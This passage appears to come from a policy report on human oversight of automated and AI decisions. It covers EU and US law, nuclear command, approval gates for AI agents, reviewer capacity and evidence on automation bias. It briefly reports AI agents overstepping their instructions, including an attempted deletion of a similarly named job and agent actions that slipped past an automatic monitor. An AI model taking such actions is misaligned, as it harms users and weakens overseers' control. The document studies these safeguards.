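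These duties concern what an overseer *can* do. Once the lender has trained an officer and given her a working override, it can comply even if she lets 480 decisions pass without opening a file. Article 14 therefore does not generally reserve decisions for people. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this flexibility to a 2020 Commission white paper. The white paper listed human approval before an output takes effect as one possible measure, alongside later review, live monitoring and built-in operating limits. Writing about the drafts, they also found it unclear how such demanding supervision fits a product whose economic appeal is that it decides by itself.

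The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a street camera against a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker accepted one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept one in a hundred. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because both people look at the same blurred face and may trust the same software.

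The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the fields where such identification has the gravest consequences. Griesel and Matschak recall that in 2021 the Commission wanted AI never to be a stand-alone decision-maker in those fields. Dropping the second checker is compatible with that aim as long as the first remains.

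None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the omnibus. The Council of the EU gave the omnibus final approval on 29 June 2026 (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council agreed on both dates before the final talks.

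### American states

The United States has no federal equivalent to Article 22, and the states have legislated sector by sector. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey for the Social Science Research Council, Khan (2026) sorts the state bills into four categories.

The weakest category requires simple human review. Virginia's HB 1642, passed in 2025, forbids making criminal justice decisions, such as those on pre-trial detention, sentencing and parole, without the involvement of a human decision-maker. A judge who reads a risk score and adopts it is involved, and the law does not specify how much more she must do. Kentucky's SB 4, from the same year, covers the state's own use of AI and requires human review only for certain levels of risk or types of use. Khan also describes bills under which a business does not have to disclose that it used AI on a document,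 such as one in healthcare, if a human reviews it in any way, so even a glance that catches no mistakes would exempt the business.

A second category, which Khan calls "worker-in-command", gives staff the right to reject, modify or override an AI system's output. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would give healthcare workers this right. Such a right may have little effect if employers penalise people who use it. An early version of California's SB 1011, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept the AI system's recommendation, but a later version dropped the ban.

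Bills in the third category require the reviewer to gather evidence. Washington's SB 5956, for example, would bar schools from disciplining students based on a predictive score without an independent human investigation. The fourth category excludes AI from specific tasks altogether. Texas prohibits the use of algorithms in denying healthcare benefits, and an Illinois bill lists nursing tasks, such as triage and discharge, that AI may not perform.

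California's health insurance law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when an insurer denies, delays or changes care because it considers the care not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may sort the requests, and the law does not stop it from approving them. The law sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator who suspects rubber-stamping has to prove it from the insurer's records. It also does not cover many Americans, because federal law largely shields employer-funded health plans from state insurance rules.

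California's other major rule, on automated decisions about workers, became law on the second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that he called it overly broad and objected to notification duties for "even the most innocuous tools". He signed a later version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), this version no longer covers hiring, promotion or independent contractors. It would therefore not cover the 197 rejected applicants in the earlier shortlisting example.

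For discipline and dismissal, the text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, creates three levels of reliance on software:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee in writing that this happened. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
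- An employer that relies on the system to any lesser degree has no duty to corroborate or to notify.

The boundary between the last two levels matters most, but the statute does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. Employers have an obvious reason to say that the software only assisted. To counter this, the law shifts the burden of proof once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

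The corroboration requirement is also weaker than it sounds. When Khan wrote in August, the bill required reviewers to compile their own evidence. The enacted text lets them use either the data behind the software's output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. A reviewer who rechecks only the same data may confirm that the software calculated correctly without noticing what the data left out. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though lawsuits could cost an employer much more. A union contract can waive the law if the contract provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

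### A dismissal signed in ten seconds

An example adapted from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) shows how much a law's wording matters. An AI system reads a warehouse's timecards, flags an employee as chronically absent and recommends dismissal. A manager opens the recommendation and signs it ten seconds later. The employee's personnel file shows that she was on protected leave, but the system read only the timecards, which don't record it.

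Some of the rules below govern hospitals, schools or courts. The table treats each of them as if it applied to this dismissal.

| Wording | Source | Is the signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Not "based solely on automated processing" | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes if read literally; probably not under the regulators' guidelines |
| People can effectively oversee the system | AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if the manager was able to understand and reject the output |
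| "Involvement" of a human decision-maker | Virginia HB 1642 | Probably |
| "Human involvement", with three conditions | California's privacy rules | Probably not |
| A person must corroborate the decision | California SB 947 | Doubtful, and the employer has to prove it |
| A professional decides after considering the individual's history | California SB 1120 | No |
| Independent human investigation | Washington SB 5956 | No |

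Virginia leaves "human involvement" undefined, but California's privacy rules define it. They require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The manager may meet the first and last conditions but fails the second, having never opened the personnel file. According to National Law Review, sufficient human involvement exempts a company from these rules. The warehouse therefore loses the exemption and has to meet the compliance duties for automated decisions, but failing the test doesn't itself make the dismissal unlawful.

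Courts would have to decide how much review counts as "meaningful review", another phrase that Khan finds in American bills. The United Kingdom's 2025 data law similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. Time alone is poor evidence of meaningful involvement, although a ten-second review looks inadequate. A manager who had spent an hour on the employee's file the day before might need only ten seconds to sign, while another could leave the page open for twenty minutes without reading it.

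A court would learn more by looking at many cases. If the manager has signed 400 recommendations and rejected none, the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the software is making the decisions. The employer could reply, as with the override rates discussed earlier, that the recommendations were right. A sample of files that includes several employees on protected leave would help to settle this, because a manager who was checking would have caught some of the mistakes. A later section examines the evidence on whether reviewers do catch such mistakes.

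The signature also changes who takes the blame. Khan draws on the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a worker takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An employer that gives its manager 300 recommendations a day can blame him when one is wrong. A California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. None of the tests in the table would require the warehouse to give its manager fewer cases, although the stricter ones would make a heavy caseload legally risky.

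### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

The best-known reserved decision is the use of nuclear weapons. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. Reserving it for people imposes almost no burden in ordinary times, because normally no such decisions are made and no competitor gains business by automating them. But the statement is a political commitment with no legal force. It defines no terms and provides for no inspection, and either country would find it very hard to verify what software the other runs in its command bunkers.

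Five weeks later, the United States' defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision is harder to reverse than the statement from Lima, because only Congress can repeal it. However, it only declares policy, carries no penalty, and does not bind other countries.

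The Lima statement covers the decision and the act covers mainly its execution, so neither expressly reserves the work of informing the president for people. The US nuclear posture review of 2022 was broader and included a promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Agenda control would arise at the informing stage, because a president with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack depends on what the warning system shows and which options the staff present.

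For other weapons, US policy does not require a person to approve each use of force. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, which may then fire without anyone approving the shot.

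The directive's firmest requirement is that senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for people to handle, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The 2023 version was still current in February 2026, when the AI company OpenAI cited it in describing its agreement with the department. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

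## AI systems that must ask before they act

A law that reserves a decision for people has little effect if an AI agent can act before anyone applies it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that a company must set technical limits on what its agents can do, and not rely only on a policy of reviewing their decisions. An approval gate is one such limit.

### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a demanding version in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, on 9 December 2023. He assumed that engineers had already made powerful AI systems do what people intend, but he still expected economic pressure to push companies, and perhaps armies and governments, to hand decisions over to AI. Other people had suggested pausing development or avoiding risky kinds of training. Schulman thought those ideas were all flawed, and he called his own deeply flawed.

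In his proposal, an AI system would follow these steps:

1. It recognises that its next action is consequential, and stops.
2. It explains to a person why it proposes the action, and what the costs and benefits are.
3. It teaches the person any background needed to follow the explanation.
4. It checks that the person has understood, if need be with a quiz.
5. It acts only if the person then approves.

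Clicking "OK" would not be enough to approve a consequential action. Schulman's examples of such actions were a transaction above a certain value and anything that significantly affects a person, such as firing someone.

Schulman called the arrangement a leash, but said the word was slightly misleading because the model itself would enforce the limit. A fixed rule in separate software can stop every payment above $10,000, but it will miss a routine-looking email that could end someone's career, which a capable model might catch. But the limit is then only as reliable as the model's judgement and its willingness to stop. Schulman considered the leash challenging but feasible with the methods of 2023, and immediately useful. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another website would protect its user from some phishing attacks.

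He named two main flaws. People would press to remove the leash because it slows things down. More seriously, in his view, regulators would face pressure to bar AI systems from work the systems ought to be able to do. He said New York's subway trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them, and he could imagine every occupation seeking similar protection, which would sacrifice many of AI's benefits. An approval gate differs from a minimum train crew because it needs a person only for consequential actions. But a legislature could protect jobs by adding to the list of consequential actions until the difference was small.

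### What to gate, and who sets the gate

A spending limit is the easiest test of consequence to put into software, and it can apply to each payment or to a day's total. Effects on people are harder to specify, because the same message may be trivial to one recipient and ruinous to another. A third test is whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes applying this test in Claude Code, a tool in which the company's model Claude writes and runs software. The agent may read files and edit those in its own project without a check, partly because the project's history lets a programmer review the edits later. Stricter rules cover four groups of actions: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. In one incident behind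 these rules, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

An approval requirement can apply to single actions or to whole plans. Reviewing a plan lets a person consider one substantial question instead of many small ones with little context, but it leaves the details to the agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. This contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, although the 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the single actions were probably harmless.

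*Mandato* (2026) proposes that a person sign a digital authorisation stating which tools an agent may use, under what conditions and until when. The person can revoke it at any time. Software placed between the agent and its tools blocks any tool use the authorisation doesn't cover. The system is still being built and has no test results. For the most serious actions, *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) would require approval from more than one qualified person, and would have the system show them alternatives as well as its reasoning. Showing alternatives would somewhat reduce the system's control over which options people consider, although it would still select those alternatives.

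Designers also have to decide what an agent should do when nobody answers its request for approval. Doing nothing is the safe default, but it can cause harm in an emergency. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that human review may delay urgent medical decisions, and they want the amount of oversight to match the risk. A designer could let the action go ahead after an hour of silence, but then people would have only a veto, because the action would no longer need their approval. Claude Code's auto mode is more cautious. It uses a separate AI model to check actions in place of the user. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person, and if there is nobody to ask, the program ends.

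The most important choice over time may be who can relax the requirement to ask. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for some commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The company then relaxed the default by starting new sessions on its main individual and team plans in auto mode from 14 August, unless the customer had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Organisations can still turn auto mode off. OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

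Within three years, the pressure Schulman predicted had therefore removed human approval from most routine actions in a leading coding tool. Anthropic justified the change on grounds of safety as well as speed, but the change shows that an approval requirement guarantees little if users and developers are free to replace it. To preserve human authority, such a requirement would need some settings that neither users nor developers could change alone, and the law would probably have to impose them.

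### How many reviewers a gate needs

The number of people a gate requires at any moment is

reviewers = (actions per hour × minutes per review) / 60.

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each agent takes one consequential action an hour and each review takes five minutes, the company needs 30,000 × 5 / 60 = 2,500 people reviewing at a time. Because agents also work nights and weekends, the company must cover all 168 hours of the week. With employees who work 40 hours, that takes 4.2 people for each reviewing position, or 10,500 in total.

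The total falls quickly if the gate applies to fewer actions, and rises if each review includes an explanation and a quiz. The table assumes that these take 30 minutes.

| Consequential actions that need approval | Reviews per hour | Reviewers at 5 minutes each | Reviewers at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| One in ten | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 |
| One in a hundred | 300 | 25 | 150 |

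If one action in a hundred needed approval and each review took five minutes, 105 employees could cover the whole week. Even with the quiz, 630 would be enough, and a company running 30,000 agents could presumably afford them.

One action an hour is an assumption, but Anthropic's monitoring figures for August, given earlier, suggest the real range. Each agent averaged about 45 checked actions an hour. Giving every one a five-minute human review would occupy about 112,000 people at any moment. The automatic monitor blocked only about 28 actions an hour across all the agents, which two or three people could have reviewed. Whether human approval is practical therefore depends almost entirely on how the company selects the actions that need it.

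These are averages, and requests do not arrive evenly. If 25 reviewers receive, on average, exactly as much work as they can handle, the queue grows without limit, because they cannot make up the time they spend idle in quiet spells. With 30 reviewers, under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and widely varying review times), about a quarter of requests would wait, for a minute on average.

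Twenty-five people who each spend five minutes on a review can approve at most 300 actions an hour, however many agents their company runs. If the company doubles the number of agents without hiring more reviewers, the agents wait longer, the reviews get shorter, or someone decides that fewer actions need review.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have long had an approval step of this kind. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this step at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

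The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company also had more active developers by then, so total requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each one.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
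|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, since 68% of 3.1 is about 2.1. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on an AI system's approval alone. All three adjustments that the formula predicts took place: AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to acceptance, reviews became less thorough, and a smaller share of changes went to a person.

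The lighter review did no obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes or make more repairs than usual after AI-written ones. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects, outages and code that has become harder to maintain. They studied one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. They advise companies to plan review capacity along with output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

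Public software projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but adjusting for who contributed the changes removed the gap. The clearest fall was among contributors classed as "fleet operators", which suggests people running many agents at once. The share of their pull requests that was reviewed fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This group may be the best guide to a future in which one person directs dozens of agents, although about half of its work already went unreviewed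 before such agents existed.

### Tao's AI Mandates

In *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (2025), the decision analyst Yong Tao includes the same idea in a broader set of six "AI Mandates", which he proposes as the core of future legislation. Three would require developers to build AI systems that obey existing ethics, laws and regulations, give people the option to intervene, and get the user's authorisation before spending resources. Society would establish the other three, under which AI systems would have a legal identity distinct from people's, could not own anything, and could not vote or hold office.

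The authorisation mandate is the closest to an approval gate. In decision analysis, a decision is an irrevocable commitment of resources, so Tao reasons that a person who controls the money, electricity or machinery can stop any AI decision from taking effect. He would therefore also bar AI systems from owning property, because ownership would let them act without asking. AI systems would not have to ask before every action. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi, for example, authorises the whole journey in advance and can press a button to make the car pull over. Explicit approval would be mandatory only above some threshold of potential harm.

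Tao would let market forces set that threshold, possibly with a regulator's recognition. He reasons that a passenger who feels unsafe will not order another ride. That protects passengers, but a pedestrian or a dismissed employee is not the customer and cannot take their business elsewhere. And Schulman expected market forces to remove the gate. The mandates have little support beyond Tao's argument. He calls them illustrative, the paper is a preprint by a single author, and no government or developer appears to have tested or adopted them as a set.

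### Speed, and gates for rare and grave actions

The strongest practical objection is that requiring approval removes the speed that people use AI for. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user who must approve every command and file change cannot start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first.

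Defenders of gates can reply that a gate need not cover every command. An agent that waits five minutes for approval after each hour of work loses about 8% of its time, but if only one hour in a hundred ends in a request, it loses less than 0.1%. These waits must stay short, since an agent that sits idle for eight hours overnight once in every hundred hours of work loses about 7%. A company with reviewers working in shifts can avoid overnight waits more easily than a single user can. Anthropic itself says that auto mode does not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

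Human review of grave actions depends on finding them among the ordinary ones, and at high volumes software has to do most of the sorting. In an early test of auto mode, the automatic check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. That sample is too small to give a precise miss rate, but at 17%, a company whose agents attempted 300 grave actions an hour would let about 51 go ahead without a person seeing them.

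Asking rarely may not be enough to make people attentive, either. In a later Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous request among their normal ones. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused it less often as requests accumulated, which favours making fewer requests, but even early in a session they refused only about 17% of the time. Anthropic sells the automatic check, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so careful engineers might do much better. Still, the result supports Schulman's view that a grave request should come with an explanation and a test of understanding, though spending half an hour on this is practical only if a company asks rarely.

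Limiting approval gates to grave actions makes them practical, but it also narrows what they protect. The gates suit single acts that nobody can undo, such as deleting a hospital's records or transferring a company's reserves. They would have done little about the lender's gradual loss of control, because hardly any of its 480 daily loans would have been grave enough to need approval.

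## What human reviewers achieve in practice

Share floors, reserved decisions and approval gates all assume that a person who looks at a decision can improve it, or at least stop a bad one. Michigan's experience with benefit fraud supports that assumption. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a later audit found that 93% of the accusations nobody had reviewed were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still a terrible error rate, but the reviewers probably prevented many false accusations. The state later agreed to involve a person in every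 finding of fraud.

But MIDAS was so bad that almost any attentive person could have improved on it. Reviewers have a harder time improving on a system that is usually right.

### People with AI, compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, which is also how most review rules work.

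Most of those systems were older prediction tools. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It uses 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Both analyses report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect.

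| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (+0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (−0.54).

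An experiment in the 2024 analysis shows both outcomes. Participants did several tasks with the same interface and a system of the same accuracy. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the system alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The figures for classifying pictures of birds were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the system.

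There are three reasons to treat the 2026 figures with some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI system alone, so the second row of the table rests on a small part of the data. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review takes time, so many of the models studied must be weaker than those in use by late 2026, which means the results probably overstate how much human reviewers contribute, since stronger models leave them fewer mistakes to correct.

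Simple arithmetic shows why a better AI system is harder to improve by review. Suppose the system gets a fraction *e* of decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a fraction *h* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*.

Suppose the lender's AI system gets 24 of its 480 daily applications wrong (5%). Officers who catch half of these errors correct 12. But if they also overturn 3% of the 456 correct decisions, they add about 14 new mistakes, and the lender ends the day with 26 wrong decisions instead of 24. The table shows how careful a reviewer who catches half of the errors has to be.

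| AI system's error rate | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can overturn before review does net harm |
|---|---|
| 27% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

This treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful loan, officers who mainly prevent refusals may be worth having even if they increase the total number of mistakes. Averages also give little information about rare disasters. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that his early-warning system's report of American missiles was probably a false alarm, and he disobeyed orders by not responding with force. One case cannot show how often people would get such a decision right, but an experiment that measures average accuracy on hotel reviews would not detect the value of having Petrov there.

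### Green's case against oversight rules

Legislators have mostly required human oversight without checking whether it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely. The policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight required.

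The research Green reviews is discouraging. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. One of the few encouraging results came from a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

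Green's second objection is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. He cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be accurate if it is.

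His evidence mostly concerns statistical risk scores from before 2022, and he reviews the studies without pooling their results. The later meta-analyses support a narrower conclusion: reviewers often make decisions worse when the system is better than they are, and help when they have more knowledge than the system. Even this conclusion undermines many oversight rules, because organisations usually adopt a system when they think it outperforms their staff.

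Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He would require a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would move the main human decision from individual cases to the choice of system, where people have more time and can consult experts. However, the process would take longer, and the proposal covers governments rather than private lenders.

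### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. An officer may miss a forged payslip because the AI system raised no alert, or may refuse a sound applicant because the system recommended it, even though the file contradicts the recommendation. According to Green, the bias affects experts as well as novices, and persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Explanations can make it worse, since people in some experiments trusted wrong recommendations more when they came with explanations. The bias hasn't disappeared with newer systems. In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous request.

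An AI system can also influence reviewers who believe they are thinking for themselves. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave a defendant's risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. This resembles agenda control, except that the system affects which reasons people consider rather than which options.

Lack of time is the easiest cause to document. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the American health insurer Cigna, using internal records and interviews with former staff. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months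 of 2022 they rejected over 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At the average speed, Cigna's doctors would have spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 claims. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

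Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient went without care, since the reviews came after treatment. The software applied a fixed list and was not AI in the modern sense, but an insurer with a better system would have the same reason to hurry its doctors. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee called such arrangements "quasi-automation", in which somebody looks at an automated decision for three to five seconds so that the organisation can say a person made it (testimony on openparliament.ca).

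Cigna's patients could appeal, but the company estimated that only 5% would. At that rate, 300,000 rejections would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 rejections would stand. Laws that let people ask for human review after an automated decision have the same weakness, because the decision stands unless someone asks.

More time would have helped Cigna's doctors little unless they had also opened the patients' files. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but finding one would have required a test. An outside doctor who read his medical record found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

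Wrong or missing information can also mislead people who are paying full attention. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators took steps that uncovered the core. Crootof and colleagues say this accident taught the nuclear industry to look at how people and machines interact instead of blaming one or the other.

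Another possible cause is that people lose the skill that review requires. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 of them in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the kind of patients or in the season might explain some of the fall.

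A Norwegian trial reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found them more often while they had the software, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the researchers accounted for differences between patients.

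The two studies counted different growths, so they don't contradict each other directly. The Polish centres had also just made the software part of routine practice, whereas the Norwegian researchers had taken it away. The Polish doctors may have got used to having help, which is not quite the same as losing a skill. The studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use harms experienced people. Neither study addresses the danger at the lender, where new staff might never learn to judge credit. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

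Finally, reviewers may be held responsible for outcomes they don't control. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers for poor investigation, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies deserved more of the blame because they had chosen to use the system.

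The threat of blame can also discourage people from using the control they have. Many American states require doctors to consult a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company behind the score says that doctors still decide, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. It is therefore safer for the doctor to follow the score, even when it seems wrong.

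### Giving the reviewer a definite job

Crootof and colleagues agree that reviewers often fail, but blame careless lawmaking more than human nature. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices something machines do badly, knows that people do it well, and adds a person. This ignores how people and machines change each other's behaviour. They recommend deciding what the person is for, then designing the whole system around that job. They list nine roles, and the table shows how these apply to the lender.

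| Role | The officer's job | What the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | The file, time, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over if the system fails | Practice at working without it |
| Justificatory | Explain refusals | Access to the real reasons, but not necessarily power to change the result |
| Dignitary | Treat applicants as people | Time to hear them |
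| Accountability | Answer for the result | Real control; otherwise the officer only absorbs blame |
| Stand-in | Show that the lender has done something | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Only to be slower than the software |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Only to be employed |
| Interface | Pass information between applicant and system | Knowledge of the system and plain language |

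Reviewers' accuracy matters more for some of these roles than for others. A minimum human share meant to slow AI down gives people a friction role, and it works even if they decide no better than the machine. The hotel-review results therefore don't weaken that argument for a minimum. But a law meant to protect applicants from errors gives officers a corrective role, so their accuracy matters a great deal. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions often defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors, which makes it harder to ask whether they do.

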